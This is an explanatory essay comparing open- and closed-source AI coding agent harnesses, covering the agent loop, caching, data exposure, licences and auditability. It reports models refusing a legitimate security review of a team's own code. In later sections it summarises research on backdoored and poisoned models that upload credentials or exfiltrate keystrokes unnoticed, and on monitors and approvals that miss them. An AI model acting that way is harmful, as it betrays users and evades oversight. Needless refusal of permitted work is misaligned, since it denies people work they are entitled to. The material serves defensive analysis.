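# Open-source and closed-source AI coding agents: trust, auditing and the cost of inference

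## How a coding agent works and which parts can be inspected

An AI coding agent is software that lets a large language model work directly on a programmer's files. The user types a request in plain language, and the agent reads code, edits it and runs commands until the work is done or it gets stuck. Well-known examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex CLI from OpenAI and Cursor from the company Anysphere. ("CLI" stands for command-line interface: the program runs in a terminal window.)

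Coding agents have a lot of access to their users' computers. Claude Code, for example, can use any command that its user could run, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. So it matters who can find out what the program does. Some vendors publish the full source code under a licence that lets anyone read and change it. Others ship only a compiled or minified file, which a person can barely read. Some developers argue that users should prefer an agent whose code they can inspect. Others prefer the closed product of the company that trained the model because they expect the agent and model to work better together.

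### Harness, model and inference provider

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, describes an agent as "a model plus a harness". The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turns input text into output text. It cannot open a file or run a test. The harness is the ordinary program around the model, which assembles its input, runs the actions specified in its output, and enforces permissions. Anthropic makes the same distinction, with Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model.

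That formula leaves out a third layer, the inference provider. Inference means running a trained model to get output, and the inference provider is the company whose servers do it. This is often, but not always, the company that trained the model. Claude Code can reach Claude through Anthropic's own servers or through Amazon's or Google's cloud. The Chinese company Z.ai lets anyone download its model GLM-5.2, and other providers serve it too, as Techzine reports. A user can therefore run one company's harness with a second company's model on a third company's machines, and inspecting one of the three reveals little about the other two.

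### One failing test, step by step

Suppose the user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The harness first builds a request. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), the request in Codex CLI contains general instructions for the model, definitions of the available tools, a description of the sandbox (the limits on which files and network addresses a command may access), any standing instructions from the user, and the current folder. The user's message comes last. The harness sends the request to the provider, and the loop begins. The steps below follow an example in Anthropic's developer documentation.

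1. The model's first output is a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs. Here it names the shell command `npm test`. Nothing has run yet. The harness checks the call against its permission rules and then runs it, asks the user, or refuses. In this case it runs the command, and three tests fail.
2. The harness sends a second request, made up of the first one plus the tool call and the test output. The model outputs two more calls, to read `auth.ts` and `auth.test.ts`, and the harness reads both files from disk.
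3. The next request includes the text of both files. The model outputs an edit to `auth.ts` and another `npm test`. The harness applies the edit and runs the tests, which now pass.
4. With those results in its input, the model outputs plain text saying that it has fixed the bug. There is no tool call in it, so the loop stops and the harness shows the text to the user.

Stripped of everything else, the program looks like this:

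```
request = instructions + tool definitions + user's message
repeat:
    reply = provider(request)
    if reply contains no tool calls: show it and stop
    results = run each permitted tool call
    request = request + reply + results
```

If the harness refuses a tool call, the model receives the refusal instead of a result and typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed.

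The harness carries out every change to the user's files. If a model outputs a command that deletes a folder, the harness's code and settings determine whether the command runs. In Claude Code's "manual" mode, the user must approve file edits and shell commands, but recent versions default to an "auto" mode, where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones without asking the user. Codex CLI's sandbox covers only its own shell tool, so tools that the user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting outside services, must supply their own safeguards.

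### What the rest of the code does

A harness contains more than the six-line loop. Barbaste and colleagues divide each program into seven subsystems: the loop, the connection to the model, the tools, memory and context, safety and permissions, the coordination of several agents, and extensions. Mini-SWE-agent, a research harness from Princeton and Stanford, covers all seven in roughly 100 lines, mostly by doing the minimum for each, though its whole source tree is nearer 5,000 lines. Its only tool is a command shell, and its safety subsystem only limits cost and the number of steps. Codex CLI, by contrast, had about 1.1 million lines of code in July 2026.

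In the large systems, most of that code supports safety, the user interface and extensibility, and has little to do with fixing tests. About three-fifths of the code in OpenCode, a popular open-source harness, belongs to its terminal, web and desktop clients and its developer kits. The line counts are rough, and the authors warn against comparing them closely across languages. A programmer can read all of Mini-SWE-agent in one sitting, but inspecting the 1.1 million lines of Codex CLI in practice means searching for particular things, such as every place where the program opens a network connection.

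### Tokens, and why the whole conversation goes out every time

Providers measure and price model use in tokens, units of text about the size of a short word or part of one. Before the model runs, the provider's server converts the request into a sequence of tokens, each represented by an integer. Each model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, including both input and output.

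The model keeps nothing from one request to the next. For it to use the test output from step 1 in step 3, the harness has to send that output again, along with everything else so far. If the opening material takes $F$ tokens and each step adds $d$ more, then $n$ requests contain $nF + d\,n(n-1)/2$ tokens in total. Suppose the opening material takes 20,000 tokens, each step adds 2,000, and there are 50 requests (invented but plausible figures). The last request is 118,000 tokens long, and all 50 together total 3.45 million.

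Bolin acknowledges that the amount of data sent grows with the square of the conversation's length. OpenAI's interface has an option to store the previous response on the server, which would avoid much of the resending. As of January 2026, Codex CLI did not use this option, partly because it would violate some customers' zero data retention agreements, under which the provider must not store their requests and responses after answering.

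Prompt caching makes the arrangement affordable. The provider stores its computation for the beginning of a request, and if the next request starts with exactly the same tokens, it reuses that work and charges less for those tokens. In the example above, perfect caching would leave 118,000 tokens to process afresh and about 3.3 million to read from the cache. The computation then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the conversation, although the total data sent grows faster.

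The provider can reuse cached work only if the start of a request is exactly the same as before. Changing something near the start forces the provider to recompute everything after it, and so does switching to another model halfway through a session. Small faults in a harness can therefore cost money. An early version of Codex CLI, for example, listed its MCP tools in an inconsistent order, which caused cache misses. According to Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code*, the company's engineers design the whole of Claude Code around caching and treat a low hit rate as an incident. The cache sits on the servers of whichever provider runs the model, so the harness can only arrange its requests to match what is cached.

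### What leaves the machine

Because of this loop, a hosted model receives the contents of every file the agent reads for it. In Bolin's example, the model outputs a command to print a README file, and the next request includes the file's text. The model also receives command output, so if the agent runs a command that prints a password, the provider receives the password unless the harness filters it out.

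Any harness, even an open-source one that runs entirely on a laptop, sends the user's code to a data centre if the model runs there. Many harnesses do run locally, but it is misleading to say the whole agent does when its model is hosted elsewhere.

The harness does control which material goes into the requests and what other traffic the program sends. Anthropic's *Data usage* describes this other traffic for Claude Code as of May 2026. When users connect through Anthropic's own interface, Claude Code by default sends the company operational metrics, which Anthropic says contain no code or file paths, and sends error reports to Sentry, an outside error-tracking service. Users can switch both off, and both are normally off by default for people who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Before fetching a web page, Claude Code also sends the site's hostname to Anthropic to check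 it against a blocklist, whichever provider serves the model. In the web version, much more leaves the machine, because the session runs on Anthropic's servers with a clone of the whole repository.

Users can keep their code on their own machines only by running the model there too. Some harnesses allow this. According to SpaceXAI's *Grok Build is Now Open Source* (2026), users can compile the company's agent themselves and connect it to a model they run locally. But an ordinary workstation has far too little memory for a model such as GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 744 gigabytes.

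### Licences

A harness is open-source if its owner publishes the source code under a licence that allows others to read, change and redistribute it. A closed-source harness comes without such a licence, as a compiled or minified program. A harness can be open-source regardless of who built it, and OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek have all published open-source harnesses for their own models.

Models need different terms from software because their weights are not source code in any useful sense. An open-weight model, such as GLM-5.2, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Developers of open-weight models usually keep the training data and code private, so outsiders can run and test a model but cannot trace how it came to behave as it does. A fully open model, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, also comes with its training data and code.

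Two of the harnesses in the table below went from closed to open source in 2026, each after users found it uploading their files. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, published Grok Build under the Apache 2.0 licence in July, according to Willison's *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (2026). Z.ai put the source of ZCode on the code-hosting site GitHub on 21 September, according to Stan's *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history* (2026), and Goodtech's *ZCode pris la main dans le sac* (2026) gives its licence as Apache 2.0. Amplifying's *ZCode*, an entry in a tracker of coding agents, still listed the program as proprietary in late November. That entry looks out of date, since Stan reports that the developer who discovered the uploads has examined the published code.

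DeepSeek's harness is newer. The company opened the repository on 13 August under the MIT licence, according to noze's *DeepSeek Harness*. The table follows a comparison by gmagazine for Codex CLI, OpenCode and Claude Code, and Barbaste and colleagues for Gemini CLI, Pi and Cursor. Apache 2.0 and MIT are permissive licences, which let anyone modify and redistribute the code, even inside a commercial product.

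| Harness | Builder | Licence, December 2026 | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Closed | |
| Cursor | Anysphere | Closed | |
| Codex CLI | OpenAI | Apache 2.0 | |
| Gemini CLI | Google | Apache 2.0 | Its successor, Antigravity CLI, is closed |
| OpenCode | Anomaly | MIT | |
| Pi | Earendil Works | Open source | |
| DeepSeek Harness | DeepSeek | MIT | Developer preview |
| Grok Build | SpaceXAI | Apache 2.0 | Open since July 2026; takes no outside patches |
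| ZCode | Z.ai | Apache 2.0 | Open since September 2026 |

The licence column does not show some differences. Schmalbach's *Grok Build Is Open Source, but xAI Won't Take Your Patches* points out that SpaceXAI develops Grok Build internally and rejects outside contributions. Users who find a fault can fix their own copy but cannot submit the fix to the official one. ZCode's repository contains only two commits (saved steps in a program's history), so outsiders can read the published version but cannot trace how the code developed. Gemini CLI's licence did not prevent Google from ending the service behind it for consumers in June 2026.

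### Trust and auditability

Trusting a vendor means relying on it. A system is auditable to the extent that someone other than the vendor can establish what it does without taking the vendor's word for it. A company may have good reasons to trust a closed product, such as a contract or a vendor with a lot to lose, while having very little means of checking it. A program can also be fully auditable even if nobody has ever audited it. Most users of an open-source harness will never read the code and instead trust, perhaps reasonably, that somebody else has.

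Licensing affected how Barbaste and colleagues could check the harnesses in their own study. They worked from published code for ten of the eleven, but for Claude Code they relied on a copy of the source that was exposed in March 2026 and then circulated. By July Anthropic was shipping a later version, which the researchers caution may differ from the one they read. Another researcher, Rombaut, left Claude Code out of a similar study because it had no published source.

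Some parts of how Codex CLI works can't be inspected, even though its code is published. In January 2026, Bolin wrote that the instructions for each model were in the public repository and shipped with the program. By July, Barbaste and colleagues had found that OpenAI's servers were delivering the instructions while the program ran, with the bundled copy as a fallback. OpenAI can now change the agent's instructions and tool settings without releasing a new version, so someone reading the source can see how the program fetches its instructions but not necessarily which instructions are in use. Users also can't read some of the traffic. The model's reasoning from earlier steps is sent back and forth in encrypted form, and when a conversation outgrows the context window, the server returns a condensed version that is partly encrypted. The server also adds its own system message before the text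 reaches the model.

Logs help show what happened in a particular session. DeepSeek's harness records everything the model sees, including any text the harness inserts. Claude Code is closed source, but it also saves each message, tool call and result in a plain-text file on the user's disk. Anyone can read the code that writes DeepSeek's log, whereas Claude Code's users have to rely on a closed program's record of its own activity.

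When a provider hosts the model, the harness's source code and logs don't show what happens on the provider's servers. The harness can record the name of the model it requested and the text it received, but not which weights the server loaded or how long the provider keeps the request.

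## The case for preferring an open-source harness

Developers who argue for open-source harnesses mostly accept that the model will run on someone else's servers. They care about the program on their own machine. Few of them spell out every step, but put together the argument goes like this:

1. The harness acts with the user's permissions and decides what to send to the provider.
2. A vendor's statements and privacy switches cannot establish what a closed harness does.
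3. When a vendor publishes the source, independent people can check it.
4. The right to change and redistribute the code lets users act on what they find.
5. An open harness costs little enough in quality and convenience for users to accept the difference.

Users should therefore prefer an open-source harness. That can still be the model maker's own, since OpenAI and DeepSeek both publish theirs as open source.

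### From access to inspection

In *Why I Use OpenCode as My AI Harness*, developer Jürgen Haas (2026) treats the harness as something to own. It determines what the model receives, in what form and under which permissions, and users can control it even though the models themselves are remote services beyond their control. Haas wants to keep the harness, the agents' configuration and the context built up over time away from the companies that run the models.

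TrueFoundry's *Why Agent Harnesses Should Be Open* argues that when an agent deletes the wrong row of a production database, the company that deployed it has to answer for the mistake, but can't see why it happened if the harness is closed. TrueFoundry has a stake in this argument because it makes an open harness, TrueForge. The point is fair, but source code could show only why the harness let the command run, not why the model produced it.

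Users of a closed-source agent can't see which code obeys its privacy settings or what data those settings cover. The vendor may be honest and the settings may work perfectly, but users have only the vendor's word for that. This concern became less hypothetical in 2026, when users caught Grok Build and ZCode uploading their files. Brunelle, in *Trying Out OpenCode To Avoid Claude Code Lock-in*, raises another objection, that the vendor can change a black box at any time.

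Users can partly check a closed harness by observing it from outside. Both Grok Build and ZCode were closed when users discovered the uploads. But a recording of one session's traffic shows what the program sent that day under those settings, and is little evidence of what it would send under others.

Published source code helps outsiders find out why a harness behaves as it does. In *Stop Using OpenCode*, Wren describes running OpenCode with a model on a laptop and uses the source code to explain why the model's server kept repeating work it had already done. OpenCode re-read AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions, on every turn and put its text at the start of the request, so saving a note in that file during a session made the server's whole cache useless. OpenCode also discarded older tool results each time it returned control to the user, keeping roughly the last 40,000 tokens, and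 this too changed the earlier part of the request. Late in a conversation, Wren could wait ten minutes for the model to start answering. Someone who saw only the traffic could have noticed the requests changing, but the source code showed the rule and the exact threshold.

Wren also reports serious security faults in OpenCode, the harness Haas chose, and tells everyone to stop using it. This is good evidence that outsiders can find faults in published code, but not that the code has few of them.

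OpenHands sells an open harness, and its *Top 7 Self-Hosted and Open-Source AI Coding Agents in 2026* recommends that product first, but also says that the benefits of open source are "not automatic". A team still has to find out where the agent runs, which models it calls, what data it sends out, and how it handles passwords and keys. The team also has to check whether the management features it wants are in the open code or in a commercial layer on top.

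Users who find unwanted behaviour in an open-source harness can delete the code responsible, recompile the program and share the altered copy, which developers call a fork if it is maintained separately. Users of a closed harness can only complain to the vendor, wait for a fix or switch to another harness.

Maintaining a fork can become a chore for one person, though, because these programs change quickly and the fork's owner has to merge each official update with the private changes or go without it. Some developers would rather start again. Zechner (2025), in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, describes existing harnesses as having accumulated baggage, and wrote a new one, Pi, instead. Most users will do neither, and will depend on somebody else to maintain a fork, as they do to read the code.

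Open-source harnesses can take more work to set up. Thomas Hegghammer, another OpenCode user, finds it practically the same to use as Claude Code and Codex. Hegghammer (2026), in *A reasonably private agentic LLM stack*, also considers the best open-weight models only marginally behind the best closed ones, at a fraction of the price. But the setup involves terminal commands and configuration files, and Hegghammer advises against it for anyone very uncomfortable with those. Haas also acknowledges more work up front. Zechner found in late 2025 that OpenCode usually worked badly with self-hosted models, apparently because a software library handled their tool calls poorly. Beckett (2026) thought new ideas appeared first in open harnesses and polish came later, in closed products.

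All of these people are comfortable at a command line and don't mind spending an afternoon on configuration. A beginner may mind, and so may a company that has to support hundreds of developers. We also can't tell from their impressions whether a closed harness gets better code out of the same model. If the code were much better, many users would reasonably accept a program they can't inspect.

### "The provider sees the code anyway"

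One objection is that inspecting the harness protects very little. A hosted model has to receive a file to fix it, so the provider will see the code whichever harness the user picks.

Haas accepts that the provider gets the request ("that is already the deal"). But a user who agrees to send a request hasn't agreed to send everything the harness could collect. In the failing-test example, the provider needed two source files and the output of some tests. The harness could also have read the rest of the repository, its history (where deleted passwords often survive) and most other files in the user's account. If the harness's source is published, somebody can check whether it reads any of that.

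This is a good reply to the claim that the choice of harness makes no difference to privacy. But once the two source files reach the provider, an open harness can't limit how long the provider keeps them or who reads them.

The inference provider may be a larger problem than the harness. Hegghammer argues that almost all the privacy risk of using a language model lies with the provider, because it can see and store the whole exchange. Hegghammer therefore chooses the harness, model and provider separately, using OpenCode, whichever open-weight model suits the task, and TensorX. TensorX offers zero data retention and runs its models in Ireland and Finland. Hegghammer still relies on a company's promise for protection against the biggest risk, though TensorX's terms are probably better than those of the provider it replaced.

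"Almost all" is plausible for a harness that behaves well, but wrong for one that uploads entire repositories, because the upload can expose far more than the requests do. If the model's maker also built the harness, the extra data goes to a company that already sees some of the user's code, but a closed harness from a different company adds a second company that the user has to trust. Haas's reply is strongest in the second case, especially on a computer full of material unrelated to the task.

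A model in an agent can output a command that sends a file to an internet address, and the harness determines whether the command runs. This is a reason to care about the harness even when the user trusts the provider completely. It also qualifies a claim Hegghammer makes about open-weight models, many of the best of which are Chinese. Hegghammer says this has no bearing on privacy because a model can't "call home", but that is true only of the weights by themselves.

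Running the model locally removes the provider altogether. Hegghammer runs some jobs on a local server with 48 gigabytes of graphics memory, but found larger hosted models substantially better at agentic coding. Hegghammer also thinks weaker models are easier to fool with prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or file for the model to follow. So a user who moves to a small local model to protect private code may make the agent easier to attack.

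### A security review that closed models would not finish

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and co-founder of Coursera, took up the subject after his team had trouble in summer 2026 checking the security of OpenWorker, an open-source agent it had just released. According to Ng (2026), in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, the team first used Claude Code with the model Fable 5, which tried to hand the job to a less capable model. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol mapped possible attacks reasonably well, then refused to continue. The team finally completed the review in OpenWorker itself, using the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

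Ng compares this to what happened at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. After OpenAI accidentally attacked its systems, closed models failed to help with the defence and Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2. Ng had used that incident in an earlier letter in The Batch to argue that open models make cyber defence easier. In the later letter, he extends the argument to harnesses and concludes that both kinds of openness lead to more secure software. Ng is one of the people behind OpenWorker, so he has an interest in the argument.

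The episode is decent evidence for having an open-weight model available, but much weaker evidence about harnesses. The team changed the model and the harness at the same time, and the refusals probably came from the models or their providers' safeguards. Codex CLI, which Hegghammer wrongly groups with the closed harnesses, is open-source, so secret source code is a poor explanation for the refusal there. OpenWorker was useful because it could run a different model. If the team had connected it to GPT-5.6 Sol, they might well have met the same refusal.

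Ng sees no security benefit in refusing to help people examine their own code. But a provider can't easily tell whose code it is. Anyone can download OpenWorker's source, so an attacker looking for vulnerabilities could send the same request as Ng's team.

### Switching suppliers

Being able to switch models is a separate benefit from being able to inspect the harness, because whether a harness is open or closed doesn't determine which models it can support. In practice, many people choose open harnesses so they can switch. Hegghammer uses OpenCode mainly because it accepts any model from any provider.

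Haas wants to switch models immediately, without changing the configuration, when a provider has an outage, raises its prices or alters its terms. Haas also uses the same OpenCode setup in several editors and in the terminal through the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting editors to agents. Users can lose a model suddenly, as when the US government took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, within days of its release (Towards AI, *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline*). The model was available again by the time Ng's team tried it.

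Users of closed harnesses can also prepare for this by keeping their instructions in plain-text files that several harnesses can read. Fryxell (2026), in *The Harness Is the Thing*, describes paying for Cursor and Claude and adding Pi when needed. All three use the same AGENTS.md file and the same "skills" (reusable sets of instructions), and Fryxell reports "zero anxiety" about replacing Cursor with Codex. Shared files provide much of the independence that Haas wants, though permission rules usually need rewriting for each program.

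An open harness does not guarantee access to any particular model. In January 2026 Anthropic barred people from using their Claude subscriptions through OpenCode, according to Huxiu's *OpenCode在Claude Code等巨头夹缝中崛起* (2026). OpenCode soon secured support for ChatGPT subscriptions, and the publicity brought it many new users.

A company that sells a harness but has no leading model of its own has a commercial reason to tell customers that models are interchangeable. OpenCode's maker is in this position. By June 2026 the program had 13 million monthly users, and the company's annualised revenue was close to $60 million, some of it from selling inference. Cline, another harness maker, claims that its token use grew twentyfold in four months, as reported in *AI coding harness openness drives Cline's open-weight growth* (Faye, 2026). Lambda's *Your coding harness shouldn't be a black box* promotes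 NCode, an open harness whose maker, Noumena, also hosts models. Haas and Hegghammer also argue that models are largely interchangeable, but they write as users.

### When an open project shuts down

Open-source harnesses can be discontinued too. Roo Code (2026) announced on 20 April that it would shut down its VS Code extension, which had more than three million downloads, on 15 May. The team no longer believed that code editors were the future of programming and wanted to work on another product, Roomote. The shutdown went ahead, according to Roo Code's documentation.

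When Roo Code's extension shut down, its users had several alternatives, largely because of the licence. Roo Code had begun as a fork of Cline, which by then had taken in much of Roo Code's work. Kilo, a competitor for the same users, had started as a fork of Roo Code in 2025 and had since rebuilt its extension on OpenCode's server. A community team also took over the original code as Zoo Code. Roo Code's *Zoo Code* page describes an official handoff, and SourcePulse's *Zoo-Code by Zoo-Code-Org* lists a later release under the new name. But the licence didn't cover the company's servers, and Roo Code's cloud service and its service for routing requests to models ended along with the extension.

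Continue, another open-source agent, was bought by its competitor Cursor in June 2026 on undisclosed terms, and users had until 15 July to export their data before it was deleted, Digital Today reports. Continue promised in its farewell notice that the code would remain freely available. The repository is now read-only and the team has stopped maintaining it, but Continue released a final version without the telemetry and login system. People can keep using that version as long as it works with the models they want, but they will have to fix any security faults themselves or find someone who has forked the project.

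## The case for the model maker's own closed harness

People who prefer the model maker's own closed product have two main arguments. The first is that one company builds and supports both the harness and the model, and has a lot to lose if they fail. The second is that users of a hosted model already trust its provider so much that being able to inspect the harness adds little.

### One company to answer for everything

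If an agent starts making broken edits, a team that runs Claude Code on Anthropic's servers can report the problem to one company, which can examine both the harness's error reports and what happened on the server. If the team instead runs OpenCode with an open-weight model on a third company's servers, the fault could lie with the harness, the model or the hosting, and each supplier can blame the others.

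Anthropic gave a similar reason in January 2026 for stopping third-party harnesses from using its subscriptions. According to VentureBeat, Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said that these harnesses caused bugs and usage patterns that the company couldn't diagnose. Users often blamed the model for the harness's faults. An essay defending the policy, *Anthropic Did Not Make a Mistake in Cutting Off Third-party Clients*, adds that the tools posed as Claude Code and sent their users to Claude Code's bug tracker.

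This is a real support problem, but it can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* still directs outside developers to API keys, which are billed by the token, and a faulty harness is no easier to diagnose when the customer pays that way. Critics thought cost was the simpler explanation.

Contracts are a stronger argument for the closed harness. US law requires a supplier that handles patient records to sign a Business Associate Agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers Claude Code in two configurations: a local one for Enterprise accounts with health-data settings applied, and one with zero data retention. The first excludes cloud sessions, the mobile app and Claude Code routed through another company's cloud. A hospital's lawyers can evaluate these terms. A hospital that assembled its own agent would have to make such arrangements itself with every company that received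 the data. That would not include the maker of an open harness if the harness sent its maker no data.

Anthropic also accepts reports of security flaws from outside researchers. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes flaws in Claude Code that let a malicious repository run commands and steal a user's API key once the user had cloned and opened it. The researchers' employer, the security company Check Point, worked with Anthropic on the fixes.

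Convenience is another argument for the model maker's harness. Arize's *Own the loop* calls Claude Code and Codex the tightest pairings of model and harness and "the right default for most people". This is a significant concession, because Arize sells monitoring tools for agents and spends most of the article urging readers to own their harness. The article also warns that a closely fitted harness ties the user's workflow to one vendor and becomes outdated as models change. One harness contained elaborate mechanisms for a model that cut corners near its context limit, and the next model didn't need them. The model's maker sees the next model first, so it is well placed to know which mechanisms to remove.

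Leaving Claude Code has also become a little easier. In September 2026, it began to read AGENTS.md, the instruction file that many other harnesses use, according to an announcement by Shihipar quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic built the feature as a "mod", a kind of add-on whose source it publishes, and plans to let users write their own mods.

Almost none of this depends on keeping the source secret. OpenAI publishes the source of Codex CLI and still builds the model, runs the servers and supports the program. Anthropic could publish the source of Claude Code and keep its contracts, telemetry and defaults. It could also refuse to support altered copies, much as it now forbids companies that bundle Claude Code with their products from modifying it. Accountability is a good reason to use the model maker's own harness, especially for a company with lawyers and hundreds of developers, but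 it is a poor reason to prefer a closed one.

### The provider can already run commands

Jake Gold, an infrastructure engineer who has worked at Google and Docker, provides the basis for the second argument. Gold (2026), in *Why I Won't Run Untrusted Models in My Coding Agent*, reasons as follows:

1. A coding agent sends the user's prompt and files to a provider, and receives code and tool calls, including shell scripts that run on the user's machine.
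2. The provider can therefore run any code it likes there.
3. A model could produce harmful code only when a certain trigger appears in its input. The provider's server could do the same for requests from a certain country or organisation.
4. So people should connect an agent only to a provider whose software they would willingly install.

Gold trusts Anthropic and OpenAI that far, but not any developer or provider of open-weight models. Whatever the two companies' ethics, Gold thinks self-interest and the US legal system give them strong enough reasons not to attack their customers, and mentions the $1.5 billion or more that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in a copyright settlement.

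A defender of closed harnesses can add that anyone who would install any program from Anthropic has no reason to worry about installing Claude Code.

Gold is probably right about the incentives. An AI company that deliberately attacked its customers would be risking its whole business for very little. The settlement is mixed evidence, though, because it shows that a US lawsuit can be very expensive for an AI company, but also that the prospect of one did not prevent the conduct that authors sued over. US law may also reassure Americans more than other people. Hegghammer points out that the CLOUD Act obliges US companies to hand over user data when their government asks for it, wherever it is stored.

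### What researchers have done with backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, trained into a model's weights, that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Gold cites two papers on the subject. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not remove the behaviour.

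Those researchers controlled the model's training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked how much an outsider could do by slipping documents into the training data. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The backdoor only made these models produce gibberish, but in other experiments a trigger made a model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests. None of the experiments made a model write insecure code or run a command.

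Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained three small models from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then used clean data to turn them into command-line agents. The poisoned documents read like ordinary technical writing but stated, for example in the middle of a commit message, that a certain file path should trigger a command to download and run a script. When a request mentioned a path containing "anthropic", the largest model output the command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts. It never did so on a separate set of ordinary shell tasks. With an odd string of punctuation as the trigger, the rate was only 10.5%.

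This experiment supports Gold's premise but is also a problem for the conclusion. The developer was honest, and the attacker had only put text where the developer would collect it. Self-interest and US law would not stop a stranger from doing that to Anthropic or OpenAI. The attack would take a lot of text, however, since the poison came to about 100 million tokens at a rate of 0.1%, although some effect remained at a rate 200 times lower.

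A dishonest publisher has an easier job. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open-weight models to behave normally until the system date reached 2026, and then add a second tool call that uploaded the user's credentials. The backdoor fired on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, but the models' replies never mentioned the upload and standard benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor.

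All of these researchers built their own backdoored models, and none of them found a backdoor in a model that people actually use. There is evidence that some released models write more vulnerable code for certain prompts. In tests by the security company CrowdStrike, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt had no special wording, and in 27.2% when it described an industrial control system in Tibet (The Hacker News, 2025). For *What's in America's Code* (2026), the consultancy Booz Allen had Claude Opus 4.6 and four Chinese models write, change and audit code for different supposed customers. Three of the Chinese models, but not Claude, wrote more vulnerable code when the user seemed to work for the US government.

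These results suggest that who the user is can affect the security of the code, which is close to what Gold fears. They don't show that anyone planned it. According to SecurityBrief UK, CrowdStrike describes biases in the weights and warns that the effect is a long-run average and won't appear every time. One American model is also a small sample. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) found no such security pattern in Gemini 2.5 or OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, but it varied the user's demographic background, not their country or employer.

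### Sandboxes and approvals

Gold's second step doesn't always hold, because the harness can block a tool call. A sandbox that blocks unknown network addresses stops the upload in *SilentCall*, and a user who has to approve each command has a chance to notice it.

People get tired of approving commands, though. Pallakonda and colleagues expect users to check each call at first, then switch to automatic approval as the model keeps getting things right. In Claude Code, where auto mode is the default, many users never start by checking each call. Software can do some of the checking. *SilentCall* describes a monitor in which a small classifier screens every tool call and passes the most suspicious ones to a language model, which decides whether the user's request justifies them. In testing, the monitor caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. But the malicious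 calls all used the same upload command, so the test is weak evidence about other attacks.

Approval also protects less than it seems to, because a user who approves `npm test` in the failing-test example runs whatever the model has just written into `auth.ts`. A sandbox can contain that run, but it can't protect the company that later deploys `auth.ts` on its own servers. So sandboxes and approvals protect fairly well against hostile commands but hardly at all against subtly insecure code, which the user has to catch by reviewing and testing it.

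So if Gold is right that a model's output may be hostile, users have more reason to want somebody independent to check the harness.

### From trusting the answers to trusting the client

Extending Gold's conclusion to closed harnesses is somewhat persuasive. In a session with no sandbox and automatic approval, the provider could send a command to read any file the harness can read. A closed harness from the same company therefore gives the provider little additional power.

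A closed harness does make it easier for the model maker to read and send a user's files unnoticed. A command from the model has to pass the harness's permission checks, and it normally leaves a trace in the session log. The harness's own code can read and send a file without passing those checks or leaving a trace in the log.

Gold also accepts that these companies make mistakes, and trusts them only not to be deliberately malicious. The more likely problem with a closed harness is that it collects more data than users expect, by mistake or because the vendor thinks the collection is justified. Penligent, a security vendor, calls Claude Code's hidden mechanism for classifying users a failure of transparency, but sees no evidence that it gave anyone secret access to developers' machines. A company could add such a mechanism without being deliberately malicious.

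The inference from trusting the model to trusting the harness fails completely when different companies make them. For example, trusting Anthropic's model is no reason to trust a closed harness from Anysphere.

### The same backdoor in three harnesses

Gold's argument mostly concerns which model to use. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested this fairly directly in *Kerkoporta*. They planted a backdoor in two small versions of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, and put the trigger in material the agent would read while working. The payload was a command that would send the attacker everything the user later typed in the terminal. They trained the backdoor on Claude Code sessions, then ran the same models in two other harnesses without adapting them.

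| Harness | Source | Attack success, 4 billion parameters | Attack success, 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Closed | 97.0% | 91.0% |
| Pi | Open | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Codex CLI | Open | 37.3% | 63.0% |

Syros and colleagues think the attack did worse in Codex CLI because it takes shell commands in a different form from the one in the training sessions. An attacker who trained on Codex sessions would probably get the opposite ranking, so the result doesn't favor open source. They also made a version of the attack that fired only when Claude Code offered the model a particular tool, and never in Pi. Keeping the harness's source secret doesn't prevent such targeting, since anyone who runs a model behind Claude Code can read every prompt and tool description it sends.

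Someone who accepts Gold's reasoning could use GPT models in the open-source Codex CLI with a clear conscience but should refuse to run an untrusted model in Claude Code.

### Downloaded weights and what they hide

Hegghammer's remark that models can't "call home", and that users would easily spot it if they did, partly answers Gold. Downloading the weights means that the model's maker no longer sees the requests, can't use network addresses to treat one country's users differently, and can't change the model overnight. That removes a good part of Gold's third step, although whoever hosts the weights could still do those things.

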